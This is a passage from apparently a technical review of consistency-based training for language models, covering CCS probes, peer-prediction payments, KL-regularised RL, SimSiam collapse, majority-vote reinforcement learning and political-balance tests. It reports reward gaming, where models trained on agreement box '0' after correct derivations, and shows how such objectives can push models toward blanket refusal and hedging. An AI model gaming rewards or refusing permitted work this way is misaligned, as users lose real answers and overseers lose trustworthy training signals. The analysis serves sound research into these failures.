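Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem that covers the probabilities in between. It uses a slightly corrected confidence term, the square of the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. They start with any probe and any rule, and on each question where the two give different answers, they replace both of the probe's probabilities with one minus their value. For example, if p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence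 term is 0.1² = 0.01. After the flip, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.8 and the probe gives the opposite answer, but both terms are still 0.01. Any probe can therefore be turned into one that follows an arbitrary rule without changing the loss.

These theorems show that such probes exist as functions, but not that a linear probe can represent them or that training would find them, as Farquhar and colleagues say explicitly. Their experiments examine what training finds in practice.

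In the simplest experiment, the researchers used prompts that asked whether a film review was positive or negative, and added a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of each. They trained 50 CCS probes on the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, changing only the random starting weights. Without the extra words, the probes classified the reviews well. When the words were added, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

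No real dataset looks like that, so the next experiment used a person's opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then stated at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. The probes learned to predict Alice's stated opinion instead of the review's sentiment, which is close to sycophancy. With T5-FLAN-XXL, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the prompt had to repeat Alice's opinion several times before the probes followed it. Farquhar and colleagues also caution that the probes may only detect whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the statement, and may not represent her beliefs at all.

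In a third experiment, the prompt implied Alice's opinion on the question at hand without stating it. It showed her classifying short texts by topic and giving wrong answers whenever the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave the answer Alice would have given. They did well on other topics, so this wasn't a general failure. The effect didn't appear in the accuracy of probes on T5-FLAN-XXL.

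Farquhar and colleagues also compared CCS with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which data vary most, using the same pairs of statements but no consistency loss. The simpler method did about as well, and the two agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. Much of the success of CCS may therefore come from the paired statements and from truth being prominent in the activations, with the consistency loss contributing little. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the weakness similarly. Normalisation removes the most prominent difference between the paired statements, and CCS then relies on the next most prominent one being knowledge.

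An obvious remedy is to add rules. If each review appeared once with Alice approving and once with her disapproving, a rule that the answer must stay the same would exclude her opinion. BCT's paired prompts work this way. Farquhar and colleagues expect extra rules to remove crude distractions such as "Banana". They doubt that rules can isolate knowledge, because a language model can represent the beliefs of many people and groups, and a coherent set of false beliefs satisfies the same rules as a true one.

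The results carry over only partly to consistency training. Training all of a model's weights allows far more ways to fit the loss than training a linear probe, including changes to the activations themselves. But a language model starts with mostly sensible answers, while a probe starts from random weights.

### Paying people to agree

The same difficulty arises when someone pays people for judgements that nobody can check. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) considers workers who label images or students who grade each other's assignments in large online courses. A natural solution is to pay each worker for matching another worker's report on the same item. Economists call such schemes peer prediction.

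If workers are paid only for matching each other's reports, they can all earn the maximum by reporting "good" without looking at the items. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no worker can gain by changing strategy alone. If everyone else reports "good", a worker who studies an item and correctly reports "bad" loses the payment. Dasgupta and Ghosh note that more elaborate schemes had the problem too. In some, always reporting "good" and always reporting "bad" are both equilibria, and at least one pays more than honest reporting.

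Their solution uses the fact that each worker judges several items. The payment for one item is A − B, where

- A is 1 if the two workers' reports on that item match and 0 if they don't
- B = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), where a and b are the shares of "good" among the two workers' reports on other items, with no item in common

B is how often the two would match if each reported at random with their usual frequencies. The payment therefore rewards agreement on an item only to the extent that it exceeds agreement on unrelated items. If both workers always report "good", A is 1, but a and b are also 1, so B is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 and the payment is 1 − 1 = 0.

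The table gives average payments when half of the items really are good and both workers use the same strategy.

| Strategy | A | B | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always report "good" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Report honestly, right 90% of the time | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Report the opposite of one's honest judgement | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Follow an irrelevant feature that half the items have | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

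(The simplified formula in the paper gives half the honest payment shown here, because a factor of 2 drops out between two lines of the derivation.)

Always reporting "good" now earns nothing on average, but it is still an equilibrium because a worker who deviates alone also earns nothing on average. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that honest reporting with full effort is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more. The advantage of honesty shrinks when most items have the same answer. If 90% of the items are good, the payment for honest reporting falls from 0.32 to about 0.12.

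A developer could apply this correction to a language model by measuring how often its answers to two wordings of the same question match, then subtracting how often its answers to different questions match. A model that always says "yes" or always refuses would then score zero. Mancoridis and Hitzig's correction subtracts a fixed guessing rate instead, so it doesn't reduce these models' scores to zero.

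The last two rows of the table show that, even with the correction, reversing every judgement scores as well as reporting honestly. CCS has the same ambiguity about which output means "yes". Dasgupta and Ghosh show that a small chance of each item being judged by a trusted, honest worker rules out essentially every equilibrium except the honest one. For a language model, a small number of questions with known answers might serve the same purpose.

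The irrelevant feature is more of a problem. If both workers report "good" for every image with a blue background, they always match, and they earn more than honest workers who sometimes make mistakes. Dasgupta and Ghosh's theorem excludes this strategy by assuming that workers observe only a noisy impression of an item's quality. Dasgupta and Ghosh also assume that workers don't know who else is rating an item, so they can't collude. Neither assumption suits a language model, because its two answers come from the same weights and it can see the whole question. It can base both answers on the question's topic, or refuse every question on one topic and answer the rest. These are the arbitrary rules in Farquhar and colleagues' proof, and subtracting agreement on unrelated questions doesn't remove them.

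### How optimisation can favour refusal

An empty policy with a perfect score would matter little if training had no tendency to move toward it. Reinforcement learning on language models usually maximises

average reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ old policy)

where the old policy is the model before training and β sets the price of moving away from it. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy for this objective. For a response y with reward R(y), setting the derivative to zero gives

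R(y) − β × [log(new(y) / old(y)) + 1] + λ = 0

where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives

new(y) ∝ old(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Suppose a model refuses 2% of the time and otherwise gives a real answer. Refusals score 1.0 because they never conflict with each other, and real answers score 0.7 because they sometimes do. With β = 0.05, the odds of a refusal rise by a factor of exp(0.3/0.05), or about 403. The old odds were 0.02/0.98, so the new odds are about 8.2 to 1, and the model refuses about 89% of the time.

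| β | Refusals at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6% |
| 0.2 | 8.4% |
| 0.1 | 29% |
| 0.05 | 89% |
| 0.02 | over 99.9% |

Refusals become the majority once β falls below about 0.077, so a fairly small decrease in β can take a model from refusing occasionally to refusing almost always. The starting share also matters. If refusals began at 0.1% instead of 2%, the same β of 0.05 would raise them to only 29%.

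*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the old policy gives every option some probability, the optimal new policy does too, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. This is correct in the strict sense that no response's probability falls to zero, but with β = 0.02 the model gives a real answer only about once in 67,000 responses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how, as β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses that the old policy could produce.

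That formula also assumes that the model can represent the optimum exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines what happens when it can't and the reward only separates valid outputs from invalid ones. Once β is small enough, any policy that produces more valid outputs scores higher than one that stays closer to the original model. A policy that repeats one valid output is easy to represent, so training tends toward it, and the penalty fails to preserve variety as intended.

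*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the KL penalty only counteracts it. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that the model produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. This would help when there are several good answers and training keeps only one, but it doesn't correct a reward that is wrong. If the only outcomes were refusing, with a reward of 1.0, and answering, with a reward of 0.7, the model would still refuse 59% of the time.

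The calculation so far holds the scores fixed, but agreement rewards change with the policy. How they change depends on what the scorer counts as agreement.

Suppose the scorer penalizes only contradictions. A refusal contradicts nothing, so it always scores 1.0. A real answer scores 1.0 when paired with a refusal and 0.7 on average when paired with another real answer. With 2% refusals at the start, real answers average 0.706, almost the same as in the fixed example. As refusals spread, real answers are paired with each other less often, so their average score rises and the advantage of refusing shrinks. The final share of refusals is lower than 89%, but still far above the initial 2%.

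A scorer that requires the two responses to match produces the opposite pattern. If the model refuses with probability s, independently on each wording, and real answers match each other 70% of the time, a refusal scores s on average and a real answer scores 0.7 × (1 − s). When s is 2%, a refusal scores 0.02 and a real answer scores 0.69, so training reduces refusals. The two scores are equal at s = 0.7/1.7, or 41%. Above that point refusals score higher, so training increases them, which raises their average score further. On a harder question, where real answers match only 20% of the time, the threshold falls to 17%.

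A matching reward therefore discourages refusal in a model that rarely refuses, but strengthens it on questions where the model already refuses often or where its answers vary. The example assumes the model refuses at random. If it refuses whole categories of question, its refusals match each other from the start, and the reward no longer discourages them.

### Whether training reaches the empty solution

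Defenders of consistency objectives can accept all of this and reply that training takes small steps from a starting point rather than searching every possible policy for the best score. An empty optimum therefore matters only if those steps lead to it. The best evidence for this comes from image recognition, where researchers have trained networks on agreement alone for years.

*Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) describes a network trained to produce similar outputs for two altered versions of one photograph, such as two different crops. The loss is the negative cosine similarity, which reaches its minimum of −1 when the outputs point in the same direction. A network that gives the same output for every photograph reaches that minimum but is useless, a failure researchers call collapse.

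Chen and He's method, SimSiam, passes one of the two outputs through a small extra network, the predictor, and compares the result with the other output. It also applies a stop-gradient, which treats the other output as a constant when calculating how to change the weights. The weights therefore change only to bring the predictor's result closer to the other output, not the reverse. The two outputs then swap roles.

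To test what the network had learned, Chen and He froze it and trained a simple classifier on its outputs, using photographs from a thousand categories. The classifier was right 67.7% of the time. When they removed the stop-gradient and changed nothing else, the loss quickly fell to −1, the outputs became identical for all photographs, and accuracy dropped to 0.1%, no better than guessing. This empty solution was also available in the run with the stop-gradient, but training did not reach it.

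The predictor was just as necessary, because without it the network collapsed again even with the stop-gradient. Chen and He explain that when each output takes a turn as the constant, the two updates add up to half the update that training would make with no stop-gradient. The direction is the same, so the network still collapses.

Chen and He did not claim to know why the full method avoids collapse, which they wrote "still remains as an empirical observation". They suggested that a randomly initialised network is unlikely to start with constant outputs, and that the method never adjusts all the targets together in a way that would make them identical. In *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021) studied simple linear networks and found that the predictor, the stop-gradient and weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero,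 all affect whether collapse occurs.

More recent theory refines the reply and limits it. *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Ponce, Terver and colleagues, 2025) proves that training with a stop-gradient doesn't, in general, minimise the agreement loss or any other smooth function. If training converges, it generally reaches a solution that hasn't collapsed. In linear networks, minimising the agreement loss directly always leads to collapse. *Connecting Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture with Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2024) reaches a similar result for a related method with a linear predictor, where the outputs shrink exponentially to zero without the stop-gradient. SimSiam avoids the empty optimum because it isn't really optimising agreement, so it is weak evidence that optimising agreement is safe.

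Even then, the guarantee is conditional. When Ponce and colleagues trained networks on video, the procedure didn't appear to settle, although accuracy improved for part of the run. In their small simulations it usually settled, but sometimes on a trivial solution.

Other image methods change the objective so that a constant output no longer scores well. Contrastive methods also push apart the outputs for different photographs, much as Dasgupta and Ghosh subtract agreement on unrelated items. These methods work less well with fewer pairs to push apart, according to *Implicit Contrastive Representation Learning with Guided Stop-gradient* (Lee and Lee, 2025). Lee and Lee instead compare outputs for different photographs to decide which output to hold fixed, and their version avoids collapse even without a predictor. Another approach requires the outputs to vary by at least a set amount across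 photographs. Like the confidence term in CCS, this rules out one empty solution but leaves others possible.

For language models, the relevant difference is whether the target moves. BCT and ACT keep it fixed, but rewarding agreement between two fresh samples is closer to SimSiam without the predictor. Each answer is scored against the other as if the other were fixed, but because this happens in both directions, the updates together raise agreement directly, without SimSiam's protection against collapse.

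A trained language model starts with varied and mostly relevant answers, so it is far from any policy that gives the same answer to every prompt. But unlike a randomly initialised image network, it has already learned to refuse, and a refusal fits almost any prompt. Some language models have collapsed under majority-vote rewards, so a good starting point is not always enough to prevent this.

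## Whether training reaches the empty solutions under majority-vote rewards

Majority-vote training gives the most direct evidence on whether training reaches the empty solutions, because it rewards only agreement and several groups have compared it with training on correct answers. In many runs, accuracy rose about as much as it did with correct answers. In others, it rose for a while and then fell, sometimes to near zero.

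### How the method works and what it gains

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced the best-known version, test-time reinforcement learning. It trains a model on the same questions that will later test it, without using the answers. For each question it does the following:

1. Sample 64 responses from the current model.
2. Extract the final answer from each one.
3. Reward the responses that match the most common answer.
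4. Update the model with GRPO, using 32 of the 64 responses.

The votes always come from the latest version of the model, so the target changes as the model is trained. The table gives percent accuracy before and after training. AIME and AMC are mathematics contests, and GPQA-Diamond is the only multiple-choice test of the four.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
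| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Practice on the test questions doesn't explain all of this, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on the benchmarks it hadn't trained on.

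The main reason for the gains is that a vote is usually more accurate than a single response. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) found that Qwen3-4B-Base solved 18.5% of the hardest MATH-500 problems on a single try, while the majority answer from 64 tries was right on 50.3%. Training toward the vote therefore has plenty of room to raise single-try accuracy.

This advantage depends on wrong answers being scattered. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and each vote is taken over 64 samples. If its wrong answers are all different, the right answer wins almost every vote. If the question is yes/no, its wrong answers are all the same, and the right answer wins only about 5% of votes. This may be part of why the gains on GPQA-Diamond were so small, though those questions also require knowledge that the model may not have.

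Even when the vote picks a wrong answer, many responses still get the correct reward. If three of sixteen responses share a wrong answer, two are right, and the other eleven each give a different wrong answer, the vote picks the wrong answer, but those eleven still correctly get a reward of 0. On questions that Qwen3-1.7B-Base got right only some of the time, Wilson and colleagues found that the majority-vote reward differed from the true reward on just 7.5% of responses.

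Some of the improvement has less to do with reasoning. A response with no extractable answer gets no reward, so the model also learns to present its answer in the expected format. Wilson and colleagues caution that Qwen models improve even under rewards unrelated to correctness, which makes the Qwen results weaker evidence for majority-vote rewards than they appear.

### The size of each push

GRPO's treatment of a vote depends only on v, the share of responses in the group that match the majority answer. Those responses score 1 and the rest score 0, so the group's average is v and its standard deviation is √(v(1 − v)). Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives

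- for each response that matches: (1 − v)/√(v(1 − v)) = √((1 − v)/v)
- for each response that doesn't: −v/√(v(1 − v)) = −√(v/(1 − v))

For a group of 16 responses, the pushes are as follows.

| Responses that match | Push on each match | Push on each dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +2.08 | −0.48 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | (no dissenters) |

Training reinforces each matching response most strongly when the vote is weakest, because few responses share the credit. If a wrong answer wins the vote with only three of sixteen responses, GRPO reinforces each of the three eight times as strongly as it would if fifteen had agreed. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) makes the related criticism that voting can amplify noise when consensus is weak.

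At the other end, when fifteen of sixteen responses agree, training pushes the one that differs down fifteen times as hard as it pushes each of the others up. If that response is the only correct one, the vote exactly reverses the update on that question, since a reward for correctness would have given it +3.87 and the other fifteen −0.26 each.

A right answer that has become rare has little chance of recovering through training on its own question. If its probability is 1%, about 85% of groups won't contain it, and when it does appear, training pushes its probability down strongly.

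### Collapse onto one answer

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority-vote rewards long enough to see what happens after the early gains (*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*). They used RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. Each training step used 16 problems, with 32 responses per problem. They measured accuracy on contest problems outside the training data.

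With training problems from MATH or past AIME contests, the model's peak accuracy was about double its starting accuracy and roughly equal to the peak from training on correct answers. With DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, accuracy at first rose just as fast. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final accuracy from training on correct answers, then fell sharply, while the run with correct answers kept improving. The MATH run also collapsed after more than two passes through the data.

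The reward jumped as accuracy fell, and the model's outputs became nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This meets the first section's test for a shortcut. Repeated problems can't explain the DAPO collapse, because at 16 problems per step the model reached its peak after seeing at most 55% of the collection, each problem once.

Shafayat and colleagues used a KL penalty with a coefficient of only 0.001. By the formula in the previous section, raising one response's reward just 0.01 above another's would multiply its relative odds by e^10, or about 22,000, at the optimum. A penalty that small hardly constrains where training ends up, though it may slow training down.

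Shafayat and colleagues attribute the collapse to the objective itself, which a constant answer satisfies perfectly. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that outputs "0" for every mathematics problem.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, caught a model doing exactly this. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority-vote rewards, and its accuracy improved for a time before collapsing after about 500 steps. They print two of its responses from step 846:

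- One question asks how to prepare a sucrose solution of a given concentration with 100 g of water. The model works out that this takes 0.2 moles × 342 g/mole = 68.4 g of sucrose, which is correct, and then puts 0 in the answer box.
- The other asks for the maximum speed of a wheel under a driving torque τ₀ and a resisting torque kω. The model correctly derives τ₀/k, and then puts 0 in the answer box.

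Both responses earned the full reward of 1 because every other response in the group also ended in 0. The model could evidently still solve these problems, but training had changed its final answer, the only part of the response that the reward depended on.

*Co-rewarding* (2025), which proposes a fix, reports the same thing in its plain majority-vote baseline runs. These runs quickly reached the highest reward on both MATH and a version of DAPO. Responses became short, and accuracy rose briefly before falling to near zero. In one example from the paper, the reasoning steps are right but the boxed answer is again 0.

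Rahman and colleagues' other runs had mixed results. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training on mathematical text, improved at both mathematics and science under majority voting. When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on science, its reward rose suddenly and then its accuracy fell. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics while its training reward increased.

### One answer per question, or one answer for everything

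Majority-vote training can also fail in a milder way. A model may still respond to what each question asks and settle on one answer to it, but some of those answers are wrong.

Settling in this way can greatly improve average accuracy. If Qwen3-4B-Base had settled on its initial majority answer to each of the hardest MATH-500 problems, its single-try accuracy would have risen from 18.5% to 50.3%, but it would have gotten the other half of the problems wrong every time. A model that answers "0" to everything earns the same reward but is right only when the answer is 0.

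*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons the vote on a single question can be wrong. The model's most probable answer may be wrong, or an unlucky sample may have put a wrong answer ahead. Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the right one 35% of the time and scattered others for the rest. The right answer gets more votes than that wrong one in about a third of groups of 16 samples, but in only about 3% of groups of 1,000. Extra samples reduce the sampling noise, but on this question they make the vote wrong more often. Wang and colleagues note that a wrong most-probable answer generally can't be identified without outside supervision, so their method deals only with the sampling noise.

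How a model goes from settling on an answer to each question to giving the same answer to every question is less clear. Unanimous groups produce no update, so the change must come from questions where responses still differ. On a very hard problem, two or three responses of "0" may be enough to win the vote, and GRPO then reinforces them strongly. Because the model uses the same weights for all questions, "0" becomes slightly more likely on other questions too, and wins more votes. Easy problems counteract this, because a response of "0" loses the vote there and is strongly penalized. This would be consistent with the model collapsing earlier on DAPO than on the easier MATH collection, but none of these experiments tracks the process directly.

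### Why wrong votes can cancel out

In Zuo and colleagues' experiments, the majority answer itself improved during training, from 66.4% to 85.2% correct for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. If each question's vote affected only that question, training could not have improved on the initial majority answers. Wilson and colleagues attribute the improvement to the way each update combines contributions from a whole batch of questions. At batch sizes of 64 to 128, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question.

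What matters is then whether the errors from different questions point the same way. Let B be the number of questions in the batch and ε the share with a wrong majority. Let ρ_g be the average alignment between the correct updates for different questions, where 0 means no shared direction and 1 means the same direction, and let ρ_e be the same quantity for the errors. If errors and correct updates are about the same size on each question, the error at right angles to the correct batch update has relative size R, where

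R² = ε × (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

The table shows R for two batch sizes, assuming half the votes are wrong and ρ_g is 0.02, a value close to what Wilson and colleagues measured on questions where the majority answer was correct.

| Alignment of errors (ρ_e) | R with 256 questions | R with 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Unrelated errors largely cancel, because their sum grows with the square root of the batch size while the correct signal grows in proportion to it. Increasing the batch size doesn't cancel errors that share a direction. For Qwen3-4B-Base before training, the errors' measured alignment was between 0.0002 and 0.0004, about the same as for a random reward.

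Wilson and colleagues then compared majority-vote updates with correct-answer updates on five Qwen and Llama models. Two correct-answer updates computed on separate halves of a batch had a cosine similarity of 0.37 to 0.84. The majority-vote update on one half matched the correct-answer update on the other about as well. After correcting for the noise from sampling questions, they estimated that the similarity between the two kinds of update was 1, within error, on every model. In one batch where the majority was wrong on 76 questions, the combined update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them.

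In a further experiment, whether reward errors followed a common rule mattered more than how many there were. Flipping 20% of the correct rewards at random left the direction of the expected update unchanged. Flipping 20% by a rule that penalised the longest correct responses and rewarded the shortest incorrect ones cut the update's similarity with the correct direction to 0.29. Flipping 31% by the same rule made the update point slightly away from the correct direction.

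These comparisons leave out questions where the model's responses were all right or all wrong, because a correctness reward produces no update on them, though a majority-vote reward often does. When Wilson and colleagues included these questions for Qwen3-4B-Base, the expected direction hardly changed, but the majority-vote update went from 14% larger than the correctness update to 62% larger, and more of it pointed sideways.

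They also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on majority votes and looked at 134 hard test problems that were almost entirely absent from the training data. The majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of these problems, and after 20 steps it was right on 13 of those 66. It became wrong on 3 of the 68 problems where it had been right. Single-try accuracy rose from 18.5% to 37.4%. Training on correct answers still did better. On all of MATH-500, it raised the accuracy of the majority answer from 74.7% to 84.5%, while training on votes raised it to 77.2%.

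Each of these runs lasted only 26 steps. Errors from successive steps were already accumulating slightly faster than unrelated errors would, and the randomness of the majority-vote model's outputs rose sharply after step 15, a rise that Wilson and colleagues didn't analyse. Their results are compatible with the later collapses, because a model that drifts toward "0" on every question is making the same error everywhere, and under the formula such errors don't cancel. But Wilson and colleagues didn't measure a run as it collapsed.

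### When a wrong majority locks in

For a single question, the outcome depends heavily on the first few votes. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and each vote uses eight responses, with ties broken at random.

| Probability of the leading answer | Chance that it wins the vote |
|---|---|
| 55% | 61% |
| 70% | 87% |
| 90% | 99.7% |

A small lead can easily reverse, but each win increases the lead and makes the next win more likely.

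Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, worked out the probability of each outcome. In the simplest case, where changing one answer's score doesn't directly change the others' scores,

P(the runner-up wins) = P(Z > gap / (σ√η))

where Z is a standard normal variable, the gap is the initial difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, η is the effective step size and σ measures the noise from the votes. If the gap is half of σ√η, the runner-up wins about 31% of the time. With steps a quarter as large, √η halves and the runner-up's chance falls to about 16%. Smaller steps thus reduce the role of luck, which helps when the leading answer is right and hurts when it is wrong.

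To test this, Hwang and colleagues trained three small models on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning. Most runs trained on one question at a time until one letter reached a probability of 95%. Training continued for 300 steps on some sets of questions, and in those sets the answer never changed on any of the 1,792 questions that had locked in. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up right at the start on 113 of the 500 questions, so an early switch to the runner-up would have corrected those answers.

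The simple formula predicted the outcomes badly. In a real network the answers share weights, so when training lowers the probability of the unlikely answers, it can also lower that of whichever leading answer is more closely linked to them. This effect can favour the runner-up even when chance alone would not. Hwang and colleagues measured these links before training and simulated the votes. In the single-question runs with ordinary gradient steps, their forecasts had a mean squared error 0.057 to 0.084 lower than that of a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. A developer could therefore identify in advance the questions whose outcome is still uncertain, and use a few correct answers on those.

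Sharing weights between questions also affects which answer wins. When the model trained on 64 questions together, the initial leader won on 68% of them, compared with 83% without sharing. This is consistent with Wilson and colleagues' claim that questions influence each other, but it doesn't show that the influence improves accuracy. Sharing also changed how often each letter won overall. When answers are single letters, training on one question can pass on a preference for certain letters to others, whereas training on long mathematical responses can also pass on better methods.

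The two papers also study different stages of training. Wilson and colleagues trained for 26 steps on varied problems, while Hwang and colleagues kept training on the same questions until the answers stopped changing. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to do worse when a model revisits the same questions until its errors accumulate. Hwang and colleagues trained without a KL penalty or the commonly used limit on update size, and their results may not carry over to free-form answers or long reasoning.

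### What separates gain from collapse

Starting ability matters, but high initial accuracy isn't required. Wilson and colleagues' model improved even though the majority answer was right on only 34% of the training questions at the first step. Rahman and colleagues think the outcome depends on whether the model's reasoning supports its answers. Their Llama model often reached correct answers in mathematics through steps that didn't justify them.

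One test of this idea used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model prepared in different ways before majority-vote training. Fine-tuning on 43,500 problems with full worked reasoning led to gains during that training, and the gains were much larger if the model had first been trained on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions didn't lead to such gains, with or without the mathematical text. The standard instruction-tuned version of the model stayed flat or got worse.

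The model family alone doesn't determine the outcome. That same instruction-tuned model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, improved from 43.9% to 61.6% on MATH-500 in Zuo and colleagues' experiments. The difficulty of the training problems may matter as much. Wilson and colleagues estimate from Shafayat and colleagues' graphs that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on MATH, improved as much with majority-vote rewards as with correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on another collection, got 92% of the improvement that correct answers gave. Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger model that started with higher accuracy than Qwen2.5-Math-7B, got only 55% when trained on DAPO.

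Training length differs enough between experiments to explain much of the disagreement. Wilson and colleagues' runs ended after 52 updates. Accuracy in Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO run peaked after 400 to 600 updates, and Rahman and colleagues' science run collapsed after about 500. All three used the same learning rate. On MATH, Shafayat and colleagues' model lasted for about 1,500 updates. A gain in a short run is therefore weak evidence that the same method is safe in a longer one.

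The answer format determines which shortcut is available. Most of these methods give no reward to a response without an extractable answer, so the easiest way to agree is to repeat a valid answer such as "0" rather than refuse or hedge. In open-ended tasks, where a refusal can count as an answer, rewarding agreement could favour refusals instead.

Keeping the votes fixed would stop the target from drifting, as it does in BCT, but the update would lose some of the correct signal. Wilson and colleagues relabelled the responses from step 20 with majority answers from the original model. These labels were almost as accurate as those from the current model's votes (33% correct, compared with 35%), but the update contained only 63% of the correct signal, compared with 98% with the current model's votes.

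The simplest remedy Shafayat and colleagues suggest is to stop training when accuracy peaks. That point can't be identified from the training reward, so they recommend checking accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers.

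## Whether rewarding political balance produces hedging and refusal

Political requests leave more room for refusal and hedging than the short-answer questions used in majority-vote training, because a response that takes no position can't favour either side. Developers also want some restraint on political topics, so a cautious response may be what they intended.

### Paired-prompt tests

Paired-prompt tests give a model matching requests from opposing political sides and compare the two responses, because a refusal or caveat can reveal bias when only one side gets it. In one example from *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 wrote a ten-point critique of Christianity but declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam. It instead offered a narrower critique of particular laws and movements, with reminders that Muslims are diverse.

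A large automated test of this kind appeared in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). It has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, including requests for essays, stories and jokes. One of the company's own models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grades the responses on three measures:

- Even-handedness is whether the model helps with both requests, with similar depth, engagement and evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score low.
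- Opposing perspectives is whether a response acknowledges the other side through counterarguments, caveats or expressions of uncertainty.
- Refusals is whether the model declines to help or answer.

Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 scored between 94% and 97% on even-handedness, compared with 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Llama 4 also refused most often, at 9%. When used as graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of even-handedness grades, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. This suggests that models apply the rubric similarly, but it doesn't show that they apply it correctly.

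Anthropic's post doesn't explain how the grader scores two equal refusals. Phan and colleagues, who ran the same test, describe it as measuring comparable treatment: helping both sides with an acceptable request and declining both sides of an unacceptable one. Two matching refusals can therefore count as even-handed, and neither publication explains how the grader determines which requests a model should decline. Phan and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 8% of the time and GPT-5.5 only 1%, yet their even-handedness scores were 91% and 90%. A model that refused everything might score well on even-handedness, and only its refusal score would show the refusals.

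Hedging is harder to catch than refusal because a model that fills every response with caveats may still have a low refusal rate and a high score for opposing perspectives. Anthropic interprets a high score as a sign that the model considers counterarguments. Some of this restraint is deliberate, since Anthropic wants Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions and has used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as discussing different perspectives on abortion or gun control without taking sides.

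### Two scores for one pair

Phan and colleagues built a stricter test and a training method to go with it. The test has 50 pairs of political counterparts, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. It combines each pair with five request templates, including "Argue that…" and "Tell me how…", and the words good, bad, right and wrong to make 1,000 paired requests.

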